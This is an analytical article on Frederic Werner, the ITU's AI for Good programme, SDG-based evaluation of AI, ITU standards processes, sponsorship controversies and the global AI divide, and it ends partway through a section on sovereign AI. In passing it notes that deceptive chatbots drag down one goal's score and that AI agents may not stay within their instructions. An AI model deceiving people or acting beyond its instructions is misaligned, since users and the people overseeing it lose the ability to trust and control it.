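# Frederic Werner on UN-led AI governance and the Global South

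## Frederic Werner, the ITU and AI for Good

Frederic Werner is chief of strategic engagement at the standards bureau of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. He co-created AI for Good, a summit and year-round programme that the ITU has run since 2017 to find uses of artificial intelligence that serve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). UN member states agreed to pursue these 17 goals and their 169 targets, which range from hunger to climate, by 2030. In interviews Werner argues that AI is too important to leave to the experts, and that the Global South (a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) should help build the technology and set its standards.

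In multilateral processes, governments decide among themselves, usually with one vote for each state. Multistakeholder processes also include companies, academics, civil society and technical bodies. Werner favours the multistakeholder approach, although he works for an organisation that states govern. He wants to close the AI divide, which is the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and influence over AI and its rules.

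### What his post allows him to do

Werner is chief of strategic engagement for the ITU and chief of strategy and operations for AI for Good, according to RegHorizon's biographical page, *Frederic Werner*. Earlier, in Brussels, he directed communications and programmes at ETIS, a telecoms association. Before that, he ran marketing at the European Organization for Conformity Assessment, where he worked with the European Commission to strengthen digital infrastructure in countries hoping to join the EU.

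The World AI Cannes Festival, where Werner often speaks, says his job includes marketing and communications, recruiting members, raising funds, building a community, designing events and trying out AI tools in the bureau's own work. By shaping a UN summit and courting its partners, he helps decide which problems it features and who meets whom. The listed duties don't include setting UN policy or negotiating for a state. Seizo Onoe heads the bureau, according to his AI for Good profile, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin leads the ITU as Secretary-General. Werner gives his views on global AI governance as an official with a programme to promote, and they don't commit any government.

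### The ITU and its members

The ITU dates from 1865. In TBCY's podcast summary *Fred Werner, Head, Strategic Engagement at United Nations’ ITU*, Werner divides the ITU's work into three tasks. It allocates and harmonises the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that phones, broadcasters and satellites have to share without interfering with each other. It develops technical standards, agreed specifications or test methods that let one maker's equipment work with another's. These are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. It also helps developing countries through what UN officials call capacity building. For AI, this means training, policy advice or shared infrastructure that lets a country develop, use and regulate AI for itself.

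The ITU's work on AI falls mainly under the second and third tasks, and the member states authorize it. In 2022 they adopted a resolution supporting the agency's work on AI for sustainable development at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's governing body (ITU, 2023). In November 2026 they agreed on a further agenda that covers AI, connectivity and, for the first time, lunar exploration, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026).

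The ITU admits organisations as well as states, which it describes as unique in the UN system. Its 2026 press release, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push*, lists 194 member states and over 1,000 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations. *AI for Good in a fragmented world*, a 2026 article by Cartwright on the programme's own website, gives a higher count of over 1,000 private companies plus more than 150 academic institutions. The press release is the safer source. Companies that join the ITU can attend the meetings where engineers draft standards, but this gives them much less influence than a share in governing the agency would.

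### From a summit to a year-round programme

The ITU held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva on 7–9 June 2017. The XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors, co-organised it, and 20 other UN agencies and more than 70 companies and research institutes took part, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017). Participants mostly discussed what AI might do. The 2018 summit led to 35 projects, including a focus group on AI for health (a temporary body that does preparatory work for formal standards), which the ITU ran with the World Health Organization. The May 2019 summit drew more than 2,000 participants from over 120 countries, with Microsoft as its leading sponsor, according to ITU's *3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale* (2019).

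The pandemic forced the Geneva summit online. Houlin Zhao, then Secretary-General, announced in ITU News Magazine's *AI for Good* (2020) that it was now "all year, always online". According to ITU's *Ready for AI for Good Breakthrough Days?* (2020), that year's programme closed with ten "Breakthrough Days" in September, meant to produce projects on gender equality, food security and pandemics. The online format began as an emergency measure but became the programme's norm. By 2023, according to Pizzuto's *Frederic Werner talks AI for Good*, the programme ran around 150 online events a year and had reached over 300,000 people in 183 countries. Pizzuto adds that going online brought in more women and more people from developing countries, but gives no breakdown.

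The summit returned to Geneva on 6–7 July 2023 and drew more than 3,000 visitors on site. ITU's *Working together for a better AI future* describes the closing press conference, at which journalists questioned nine humanoid robots. In 2024 the organisers added an AI Governance Day. Launch Consulting, which interviewed Werner that year, took the addition as a sign of growing concern with ethics.

The next figures are much larger, partly because they combine attendance at two events. In July 2025, the ITU (2025) announced "over 11,000 participants from 169 countries" across AI for Good and a high-level meeting held the same week to mark 20 years of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development. In July 2026, it counted over 12,000 participants from 177 countries at AI for Good and the WSIS Forum together, in a week that also included the first UN Global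 Dialogue on AI Governance. The rise from 3,000 to 12,000 in three years therefore combines growth in Werner's summit with the addition of a second event's audience, and readers cannot tell from the totals how much of the rise is due to each.

Membership figures for the programme's online community are easier to compare over time, because they count the same thing throughout. The community had over 15,000 members in early 2023 according to the ITU, 25,000 in 2024 according to Launch Consulting, and more than 55,000 in 2026 according to Cartwright. That growth is quick, but it is growth in sign-ups. Ideally, a programme meant to spread useful AI would have a figure for how many clinics or farms now use something that came out of it. Country counts have a similar weakness, since a country with one delegate attending adds as much to the total as a country with five hundred.

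### The SDGs as a test of what is good

Werner uses the SDGs to define the "good" in AI for Good. In Huawei's *To make AI truly inclusive, don’t leave it to the experts*, an interview with the Chinese telecoms company's editor-in-chief, he concedes that people could argue all day about what is good, because what is good for one person or culture may not be good for another. But the SDGs already exist, he says, and they give his team "something that's implementable and measurable" when it decides where to put its efforts. In his conversation in Cannes, which Pizzuto wrote up, he called them "a kind of lighthouse", and Pizzuto notes that 193 countries had agreed to them.

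This is a sensible choice for a UN programme. If an official in Geneva ranked projects by a private theory of the good, some member state would soon object, whereas no government that signed up to the goals can easily object to clean water as an aim. It is harder to establish whether AI advances the goals. On this question, writers on AI for Good cite two figures. Pizzuto writes that AI could positively affect 134 of the targets and negatively affect 59, but does not attribute the claim to Werner and gives only "a recent mapping" as the source.

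The numbers come from *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), a study by ten researchers from engineering, the natural sciences and the social sciences. For each of the 169 targets, they asked whether any published evidence showed AI helping or hindering it. The researchers acted as the experts themselves. For each goal, one or more of them searched the literature, a colleague who had taken no part in the search challenged the result, and they discussed it until they agreed. A single published study was enough to establish a link.

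The difference between 134 and 59 therefore doesn't measure AI's net effect. The two numbers add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 must be on both lists. Target 1.1, on extreme poverty, is on both because AI can help find poor areas in satellite images but can also deepen inequality by raising the qualifications that jobs demand. Each target also counts the same whether the effect on it is huge or barely visible. The totals also depend on what the authors happened to find, and were 128 and 58 in their 2019 preprint of the same title.

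Vinuesa and colleagues ran a second count to allow for weak evidence behind some of the links. Studies with good data on the exact question and generalisable results got full weight. Those with data of narrower reach got three quarters, anecdotal ones half, and pure theory or speculation a quarter. For each target, they kept only the highest-weighted study showing benefit and the highest-weighted study showing harm. The positive share then fell from 79% of targets to 71%, and the negative share from 35% to 23%. They were wary of treating the larger fall in the negative share as good news for AI, noting that people who build AI have reasons to publish successes and that harms often take longer to study.

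Vinuesa and colleagues also found that much of the favourable evidence came from laboratories, small datasets or prototypes, and their search turned up only a handful of cases of AI applied to development problems in countries without strong AI research of their own. Both findings bear on Werner's hopes for developing countries. They concluded that AI could widen inequality between countries, and they urged researchers to design for local conditions instead of carrying over tools from rich countries. Werner says much the same, so the study supports his diagnosis more than it supports the optimistic use of its headline numbers.

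Later researchers have tried to assess effects as well as links. A follow-up chapter, *The potential of artificial intelligence for achieving healthy and sustainable societies* (2022), looked more closely at health, cities and climate but kept the original totals. Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, reviewed 131 studies of AI that individuals choose to use, such as health apps and learning tools, and scored each use from −3 to +3 for its effect on a goal. The average was a mildly positive 1.02. However, the studies had no information on impact for 221 of the 342 uses, and the scores for the rest were based on the text of the studies, not on new measurements. The average for peace, justice and strong institutions was slightly negative because of misinformation and deceptive chatbots. None of the 342 uses had a direct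 connection to the goals on poverty or clean water.

In *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used national data from 69 countries between 2000 and 2023. They first predicted each country's level of AI development, and its score on a goal, from eight other national characteristics. Then they checked whether the parts left unexplained moved together. For clean energy access and for industry and infrastructure, more AI development than predicted went with better scores than predicted. They found no robust progress on responsible consumption and climate action, and for a time the spread of digital infrastructure seemed to crowd out green innovation. The method can correct only for measured characteristics, and the data stop before AI agents came into wide use. Still, the study tests whether AI helps countries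 meet the goals much more directly than the 2020 mapping did, and it found that AI helps with some goals and so far not with others.

The goals are measurable, as Werner says, but AI's contribution to them remains mostly unmeasured. The goals themselves also have gaps. Governments have agreed on 17 goals, but not on what to do when a data centre serves one and its electricity demand harms another. Vinuesa and colleagues call the SDGs a political compromise and point out that an AI system could improve results on a goal while falling short of ethical guidelines. A surveillance system that cut crime would be an example. There is no goal for digital technology itself, which is why *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals* (Goh and Vinuesa, 2021) supported adding an eighteenth.

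### The public record of his views

Werner's views have to be pieced together, mostly from short interviews he gave between 2023 and 2026. Several have a publisher or partner with a stake in the subject. Huawei, which makes network equipment, released its video interview with him, *AI governance is too important to leave to the experts* (2023), in December of that year. Two GZERO Media interviews, *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide* (July 2025) and *Empowering local communities using AI* (2026), appeared in partnership with Microsoft, the lead sponsor of the 2019 summit. He spoke to GZERO Media again in September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, for *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026). These interests affect the questions he is asked, though they don't make his answers false. Huawei's interviewer, for example, asks which positive outcomes AI for Good has achieved but never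 asks which of its projects failed.

Other pieces are mostly the writer's own prose, with a few quotations from Werner. He has appeared on the podcast *Regulating AI* more than once, and Mukherjee (2025), The American Bazaar (2026) and Cartwright (2026) turned the conversations into articles. Several paragraphs in Cartwright favour open-source models and sovereign AI, meaning a country's control over its own data and systems, but none of them includes a quotation from Werner. The American Bazaar paraphrases him as supporting open-source AI, so he very probably holds that view, but the wording and emphasis are the writers'.

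Even direct quotations may contain errors. In Huawei's written version, Werner says of his own programme, "I like to think we're more of just a talking shop." He almost certainly said "more than". In Pizzuto's article he insists, "We are not a talk show, and we are action oriented."

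## Who should shape the rules, and how the ITU takes them in

Werner's most repeated line is that AI is too important to leave to the experts. In his 2023 interview with Huawei, he credited it to the experts themselves. By July 2025, he was presenting it to GZERO Media as his own view. He also argues for it in his interviews.

### The argument and what it assumes

Werner argues that governments, companies, academics, civil society and even artists and athletes should help shape AI. His reasons are that AI will change life for everyone, that the people who build it tend to overlook users in poor settings, and that rules shared by many countries need wide consent.

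Werner mostly asserts the first premise. In Pizzuto's article, he predicts that AI will change how people work, what they value and how they deal with each other, and says that "everyone should have a voice" in how this happens. That conclusion assumes that people deserve a say in whatever affects them. Many readers will accept this principle, but Werner doesn't defend it, and it has limits. For example, aircraft safety affects everyone who flies, but few passengers want a say in how wings are designed.

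He gives a proper argument for the second premise. A phone app that detects skin cancer could help many people, he told Huawei, since even in rich countries patients can wait a year for a dermatologist. The hard part is making it work equally well for the old and the young, for every skin colour, and in places without reliable electricity. Start-ups don't do this unprompted, and he sums up their approach as "Build it, and we'll figure all of that out later." His argument is plausible, but it supports a narrower claim than the slogan. Since a dermatologist in Lagos is also an expert, the example is a better argument for involving a wider range of experts, and for trials with the people who will use the app, than for rule by non-experts.

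The third premise is largely an assumption. Werner counts more than 700 guidelines on AI policy and notes that Europe leans towards consumer protection and the US towards free markets, but he thinks the common ground is larger than the differences, because no one wants unethical AI or unsafe cars. It is easy to agree on that much and harder to agree on which uses are unethical, as the ITU discovered at its own summit in 2025. In Cartwright's article, Werner goes further and says that bringing diverse voices to the table "ensures" that standards reflect a wider set of realities. Their presence makes that possible, but whether it happens depends on who can write the text and who can block it.

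### From a problem to a standard

Werner calls the ITU a funnel. People bring it their problems, temporary focus groups sort them, and the results eventually reach the formal standards process. The image fits because fewer people can influence a proposal as it moves through the process.

The summit is the part of the process open to the most people. ITU sent its invitation to the 2026 event, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2025), to member states, member companies and universities, embassies, UN agencies and other relevant organisations. The invitation names Werner as the contact. People at the summit can describe a need or show a product, but they don't vote, and only an ITU member can formally propose that a focus group take the matter up.

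ITU's *Report of the third meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2024) contains draft rules for focus groups. At least four members from different countries must commit to a new group, and its subject should have "a broad level of industry interest, market relevance" and prospects as an international standard. If, as Werner's second premise holds, builders overlook poor users because those users bring in little money, it will be hard to show that a proposal on their behalf has market relevance.

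Once a group exists, anyone from an ITU member country who is willing to contribute actively may join and submit technical papers, even without being a member. The exceptions are groups whose work affects the standards bureau's own strategy or structure, which are for members only. The chair must come from a member state or a full member company, while universities and associates, a lesser class of member, may supply vice-chairs. Participants fund their own meetings, though the ITU may spend extra to bring in people with disabilities and representatives of developing countries. A group typically takes nine to twelve months to collect promising uses, check which standards already exist, and look for gaps and overlaps.

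A focus group's output goes to a study group, a standing committee of ITU members that drafts the formal texts, before it can become a standard. People who joined only the focus group lose their right to a seat at this stage. ITU (2024) acknowledges in its August summary of the rules that study groups have often had to rework the material because many focus groups lacked experience in writing technical specifications. A non-expert's contribution is most likely to be lost during this work, for legitimate reasons. An engineer can't use a requirement like "It must work in a rural clinic" until somebody turns it into a measurable test.

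Members then approve the text by one of two routes. On the faster route, a study group agrees that a draft is mature, and members normally get a four-week last call for comments, according to ITU's *About AAP*. Full member companies take part on equal terms with governments, while associates may only comment, according to ITU's *Alternative Approval Process (AAP)*. Most standards take this route, which lasts two months on average. ITU says approval and publication took around four years until the mid-1990s. Texts with regulatory implications take the slower traditional route, which doesn't guarantee companies equal terms with governments.

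Only states can vote at the ITU, but they hardly ever do. Simão Campos, an ITU counsellor, says in a training presentation, *Decision-making and collaboration in ITU-T* (2022), that he had recently seen the first formal vote in more than 25 years, and that the agreement of member companies matters for technical texts. In practice, influence comes from attending meetings with the right to object. A Kenyan nurses' association can write a paper for a focus group, but it can't stop a study group from dropping the idea unless it joins the ITU or persuades its government to speak up.

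An older ITU guide to focus groups encourages industry forums to work through the ITU partly because this can bring "greater penetration of the specifications in developing countries". This treats poorer countries as a market for standards that others have written, whereas Werner wants them to write standards themselves. The rules allow this but don't by themselves make it likely.

### Testing AI for health

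Werner's favourite example of the funnel is the joint ITU and World Health Organization focus group on AI for health. He asks Huawei's readers to imagine a mayor or a hospital manager trying to work out which of hundreds or thousands of health applications are any good. He says there was no way to compare them on equal terms, so the group created a system for testing how the algorithms perform.

A benchmark of this kind gives every algorithm the same cases, such as photographs of moles that doctors have already diagnosed, and scores the answers the same way. The testers have to keep the cases secret, or developers could tune their products to them. They also have to choose the cases well, because if every photograph shows pale skin under clinic lighting, an app that fails on dark skin will still get a high score. Werner's many voices could do a lot of practical good here, since every product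 would be tested on the images that a clinician supplies from Accra.

The framework's results are harder to establish. Pizzuto lists it first among the programme's successes, and Davison (2026), in *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*, counts health among the ITU's past focus groups. Werner's example covers the top and middle of the funnel, but in his two 2023 interviews he names no standard that members adopted from the framework and no hospital that chose a product with its help.

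### A new group on AI agents

On 9 July 2026, the ITU launched the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI at the summit. The group deals with AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf with little supervision. If an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank needs to know whose agent it is, whether that person authorised the payment, and whether the agent can be relied on to stay within its instructions. Davison reports that the group will work on common definitions, designs for identity systems, security benchmarks for continuously assessing agents, and a plan for the standards that should follow. Debora Comparin and Amir Banifatemi co-chair the group, which is open to specialists in law and policy as well as engineers. It reports to Study Group 17, the ITU's committee on security standards.

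Seizo Onoe, the head of the standards bureau, writes in *AI for Good 2026* (2026) that more than half of all internet traffic is already automated. Constantin (2026) adds in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that many organisations can't say how many agents they are running or what each may do. Constantin also notes that the ITU is starting with a focus group "rather than a rulebook".

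The timetable is the weak point. The organisers planned the first meeting for November 2026 in Paris and the second for January 2027 in Geneva. If the group takes the usual nine to twelve months, it will hand over its work in the second half of 2027, and Study Group 17 will then have to turn it into standards. Werner told Huawei that standardising too early stifles innovation and standardising too late risks harm. For agents, standardising too late looks like the more likely mistake.

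### More than a talking shop?

When Werner insisted in 2023 that AI for Good was "not a talk show", Pizzuto's article supported the claim by listing the health framework; focus groups on natural disasters, farming and assisted driving; contests in satellite imagery and in machine learning for 5G networks; and the Innovation Factory, a year-long pitching competition for start-ups. These activities go beyond talk, but most of them come before anything a patient or farmer could use.

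The number of published standards is better evidence that the ITU is more than a talking shop. By July 2025 it had published over 150 AI-related standards and had more than 100 in development, according to Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), a summary of the summit's opening keynote. It is less clear how much credit AI for Good deserves, because ITU engineers were writing standards long before the programme existed.

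A finished standard binds no one by itself. Onoe argues that companies still have a reason to follow standards, because standards help companies of all sizes reach global markets. That incentive works for compatibility, since a manufacturer that ignores the standard ends up with a phone that won't connect. It is much weaker for fairness, because an app that fails on dark skin still runs, and it still sells unless a regulator or hospital requires testing on dark skin.

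### Companies as members

Cartwright's article, in its own words, calls the ITU "the only UN agency with a public-private membership structure". Werner calls it a "multi-stakeholder model". The article's claim is too strong, because UN Tourism, another specialised agency, admits companies as affiliate members.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a more interesting comparison. Each country sends four delegates to its annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes independently. Companies can join the ITU in their own names but not the ILO, so in a narrow sense the ITU is more open to business. But companies have no vote at the ITU, while employers and trade unions have voted on international labour rules at the ILO for a century. The ITU also reserves no place for workers. If AI is going to change everybody's job, as Werner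 expects, the ILO's model fits his argument better.

### Who gets the stage

In July 2025 the summit's organisers had a chance to show how they treat dissent. They had invited Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, to give a keynote on AI for social good. Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) summarises her argument that algorithmic systems, such as those that allocate welfare, consistently harm marginalised people.

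In *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, Birhane (2025) writes that two hours before her keynote, the organisers told her to change her slides or do a fireside chat instead. She had sent them an abstract more than a month before the talk and the slides a week before. She removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she also dropped a slide accusing Meta of illegally torrenting data. She refused to drop a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers proposed adding hundreds of other logos so that the slide wouldn't incriminate those five, then told her to withdraw, and relented about ten minutes later.

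Birhane's account is very probably accurate. Her two tellings agree on the main points, and she has published both versions of the slides. She is the only source for what the organisers said in the room, but the ITU did not deny demanding cuts when it told Coda Story that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints". Birhane said nobody from the ITU had contacted her or apologised. Werner has no recorded comment on her account.

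Birhane concludes that the organisers did this because they put the interests of big technology companies and sponsors first, and she points to the programme as evidence. Of 82 speakers on the main stage, she counted 37 from industry, five from universities and three from civil society. Microsoft, whose logo was on the disputed slide, had been the leading sponsor in 2019, and raising funds is part of Werner's job. Still, most of the cuts she describes concerned Israel and Gaza, and a UN agency has diplomatic reasons to avoid offending a member state, whoever sponsors the event. Jefford (2025), in the Geneva publication *Daily Brief*, reported an accusation of censoring criticism of both Israel and big tech. Neither motive helps Werner's case, because an inclusive dialogue has to include people who name the companies and states they criticise.

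Branka Panic, who founded the think tank AI for Peace, had a milder complaint about the agenda. She told the Stimson Center that she and others had tried to bring the topic of peace back into the 2025 summit through side events, but that one session was not enough. Bogdan-Martin has addressed the wider worry about corporate influence. Asked whether companies like Microsoft should be in charge of AI governance, she replied, "I don't think business can self-regulate," and named governments, the UN, academia and civil society as necessary participants, according to ITU's *A critical moment for global AI governance*. She may sincerely believe this, but her answer does not address how many executives the summit puts on stage.

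### The Global Commission

In July 2026 the ITU brought in more executives by launching the AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, and its vice-chair is Bogdan-Martin. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists all 44 founding members. Twenty-seven run, represent or invest in companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Eight represent national governments and six intergovernmental bodies. The other three come from a mobile industry association, a business leaders' non-profit and a foundation concerned with technology and ethics, and no member represents a university.

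The Global South does fairly well by one measure, African representation. Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, counts eight African seats, and four of the eight national governments are African (Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo). But the list has no government or company from Latin America or the Pacific islands. The US and Chinese governments are also absent, though companies from both countries are included.

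The Commission has little formal power. Its members meet once a year at the summit and issue "calls to action" on trust, access and the use of AI against global problems, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission*. Its *Strategic Overview* tasks it with identifying "practical pathways", with the ITU as secretariat, and mentions no authority to make rules or direct the ITU's standards work. At their first meeting, on 8 July, the commissioners called for urgent action in all three areas.

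More than 45 civil society organisations and individuals objected to the Commission's membership that same week. In their *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), they welcomed the ITU's wider work but complained that civil society and academia were largely missing from the Commission. They wrote that such groups are too often invited only to observe, or to comment after others have set the priorities. They asked for independent seats on the Commission and a regular channel for their advice. Many of the signatories work in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, so by Werner's argument they should be included.

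Their complaint about attendance without influence also applies outside the ITU. After the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also held in Geneva that week, five civil society coalitions wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that there had been few opportunities to engage directly with governments. They also asked for help with visas for participants from the Global South. The ITU can fairly reply that its focus groups let outsiders write as well as listen, but the Commission's published description mentions no comparable role for them.

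A body without formal power can still matter if its members have power of their own. In *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), Axios doubted that the commissioners could agree on concrete goals while governments are so far apart on regulation, and thought they might have the most success in bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people who lack internet access. That seems right, because the heads of MTN, Orange, Vodafone and Bharti are members and can extend their networks without waiting for agreement on rules.

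## How Werner would close the AI divide

Most people who are offline already live within reach of a mobile network, so phone companies can bring only some of them online by extending their networks. ITU (2026) estimated in November that 2 billion people, or 24% of the world's population, don't use the internet, while only 3% live out of range of a 3G network or better. So roughly seven in eight of the people offline could get a signal. Price is one reason they don't use the internet. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs a median of 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the usual target of 2%. Many people also have no phone, and in low-income countries only 57% of those aged ten and over own one.

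### How wide the divide is

When Werner spoke to GZERO Media in July 2025, the estimated number of people offline was 2.6 billion. Half of the drop from that figure to 2 billion is a correction. The 2.6 billion was an estimate for 2024, which ITU cut to 2.3 billion in *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025). Likewise, the 2.2 billion in ITU's July 2026 press release was the first estimate for 2025, and statisticians have since lowered it to 2.1 billion. On the revised numbers, the offline population shrank by about 300 million in two years.

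The statistic officials cite most often about AI computing power is that only 32 countries have AI-specialised data centres. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, the number comes from three Oxford researchers, Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu, who checked the customer websites of nine leading cloud providers. They counted countries where a customer can rent AI chips from one of these companies, so their method would miss a university's own supercomputer. In GZERO Media's *AI for Good depends on global cooperation, says ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, Bogdan-Martin overstated the finding by saying that only 32 countries have "meaningful compute capacity".

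Other researchers have estimated each country's computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records for chips that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of data centres from public records and found that the US had 67% of the power capacity of AI-oriented sites in 2024. If companies build what they have announced, the US share will reach 73% by 2030, and ten countries will hold 93% of the total. Public records miss sites whose owners disclose little, so this method probably undercounts China. Africa and Latin America together have 3% of AI computing capacity, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026).

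Data storage is uneven too. Onoe writes that 90% of Africa's data is held on other continents. Africa has over 140 commercial data centres, most of them in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), but much of West and Central Africa has daily blackouts.

Bogdan-Martin also told GZERO Media in 2025 that 85% of countries had no AI strategy. Even a government that has published one may lack the money or staff to carry it out. Language coverage is harder to measure, because Africa alone has around 2,000 languages and a developer can list a language as supported even if its model handles it badly.

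The gap in AI use is much narrower than the gap in computing power. According to a Microsoft report cited by Brookings, 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South. People can evidently use AI without chips nearby. Most of Werner's proposals would help more people use AI well, and far fewer would change who owns the technology.

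### Why Werner puts skills first

Werner starts with connectivity, but he told GZERO Media that the aim is "unlocking local solutions for local problems". A village with a signal gains little from AI unless someone there can apply it to the village's own crops or illnesses. In Cartwright's article, he says that giving people powerful tools doesn't guarantee good outcomes, and that access has to come with "skills, standards, and safeguards". People need skills to use a tool and notice its mistakes, standards to compare and combine products, and safeguards to limit the damage when a product fails.

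Of the three, he puts skills first. He says in The American Bazaar that closing the AI skills gap is "probably the most urgent thing for the global leaders to think about today". He wants AI in the curriculum for everyone from the young to the elderly.

Across 15 African countries, only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 have basic computer skills, according to Brookings. That is good evidence that the gap is large, but it doesn't show that training should come first. A family that can't afford data won't benefit from an online course on AI, and a young person who has never used a spreadsheet needs a more basic course first. Cartwright points out that skills are the part of the problem governments disagree about least. That makes training easy for a UN agency to promote, whether or not it is the most urgent need.

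Werner connects skills to jobs. The American Bazaar describes his "two-brain approach". On the positive side, he sees people using AI to create things that never existed, instead of producing more of the same faster. On the practical side, he sees a tighter job market for new graduates and possible harm to women's jobs, especially in developing countries. Cartwright mentions a rival explanation for the tighter graduate market, that employers are correcting for having hired too many people after the pandemic. Werner proposes education as the remedy, but courses in AI won't help graduates much if employers are cutting the junior jobs where people used to learn a trade.

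Cartwright traces the warning about women to the ILO. In a 2023 ILO study, *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond estimated how many of the tasks in each occupation generative AI could perform. The share of jobs it could automate was more than twice as large for women as for men, mainly because women do so much of the world's clerical work. But exposure was greatest in rich countries, at 5.5% of all jobs, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. The warning is therefore right about women but misleading about where the immediate danger lies. Poorer countries face a slower loss. Office work has often brought women into formal employment as economies grow, and the study suggests that some of those jobs may never appear.

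### The mobile money comparison

Werner cites mobile money as evidence that poorer countries can catch up quickly. He says in Cartwright's article that countries like Kenya built world-leading payment systems without first spending decades on expensive financial infrastructure, and that AI could follow a similar path "if deployed thoughtfully".

Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched M-Pesa in 2007. A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits the customer's account. The customer then sends money through a simple menu on the phone, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. The service worked on the cheapest phones and needed no internet connection. Many agents already sold airtime, so Safaricom could build a national network without opening branches. The Central Bank of Kenya let Safaricom run the service without a banking licence, as long as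 customers' money stayed in trust at commercial banks.

AI shares some of these conditions. A farmer with a basic phone can ask AI a question by text or voice call, and a health worker or shopkeeper could act as the agent for people who can't read. The comparison is more doubtful for permissive regulation. Kenya's central bank examined the service and set conditions for it, which is quite different from a government having no rules because it hasn't yet considered AI.

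The differences between M-Pesa and AI matter more. A money transfer takes hardly any computing, whereas a large AI model uses costly chips for every answer, and somebody has to keep paying for them. Safaricom could serve the whole country with one menu, while an AI adviser needs data on local crops, diseases and ways of speaking. Above all, M-Pesa's customers know at once whether the money has arrived, but a patient who gets bad medical advice may never find out, so a poor AI service could spread as fast as a good one. This is a strong argument for the safeguards Werner wants, and a reason to expect slower progress than Kenya made with payments.

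Foreign ownership distinguishes AI from M-Pesa less than one might expect. Vodafone, the British company with a large stake in Safaricom, developed M-Pesa with a grant from the British government, and the servers stayed in Germany until 2015. Kenyans benefited greatly from a system they didn't fully control. The comparison therefore supports Werner's hope that poorer countries can leapfrog as users, but it is weak evidence that they can leapfrog into building the technology. It also suggests that "local ingenuity" deserves less credit than he gives it.

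### Small models on local devices

Werner would address the cost of computing by using AI that needs less computing power. In July 2026 he told GZERO Media that smaller technologies like edge AI could bring healthcare, education, translation and disaster response directly to local communities. Edge AI runs on the user's device or a nearby computer instead of in a distant data centre.

Small language models save money because they run on cheaper hardware. A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a model with a billion parameters takes up about 500 megabytes and fits on a modest smartphone, while one with a trillion takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a server full of expensive chips. The small model stores less knowledge and is worse at reasoning, but once downloaded it works without a connection, the only cost per question is electricity, and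 a patient's details can stay on the phone.

Developers can recover some of the lost quality by training a small model for a narrow job. Brookings gives the example of InkubaLM, a compact South African model that concentrates on particular tasks in languages such as Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and Zulu. This is probably the most realistic part of Werner's plan, because a university or start-up can afford to build such a model and speakers of the language can judge the results.

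Many people still can't afford a smartphone, as Onoe acknowledges, so a clinic or school may have to own the device. Collecting the recordings and texts the model learns from is also slow and expensive for languages with little written material. Communities may also refuse to share this material. Some Māori in New Zealand have declined to join projects for underrepresented languages because they don't trust technology companies with indigenous knowledge, and are working out their own rules for governing their data.

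### Sovereign AI and open models

The aim of sovereign AI is to give a whole country this kind of control. In its strict form, a country would have its own data centres, models, supply chains and specialists. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, cites a forecast that governments will set aside around $1.3 trillion for this by 2030. Most developing countries can't compete at that level. They also have to pay for internet access first, and the ITU has put the cost of connecting everyone by 2030 at $2.6–2.8 trillion.

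Data centres need water and electricity as well as money. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) examines countries including the United Arab Emirates, which is building very large facilities under extreme water stress, and India, which relies heavily on coal. Xie and colleagues project that electricity demand from India's AI data centres will rise 9.7-fold between 2024 and 2030 under current policies, and their emissions 7.5-fold.

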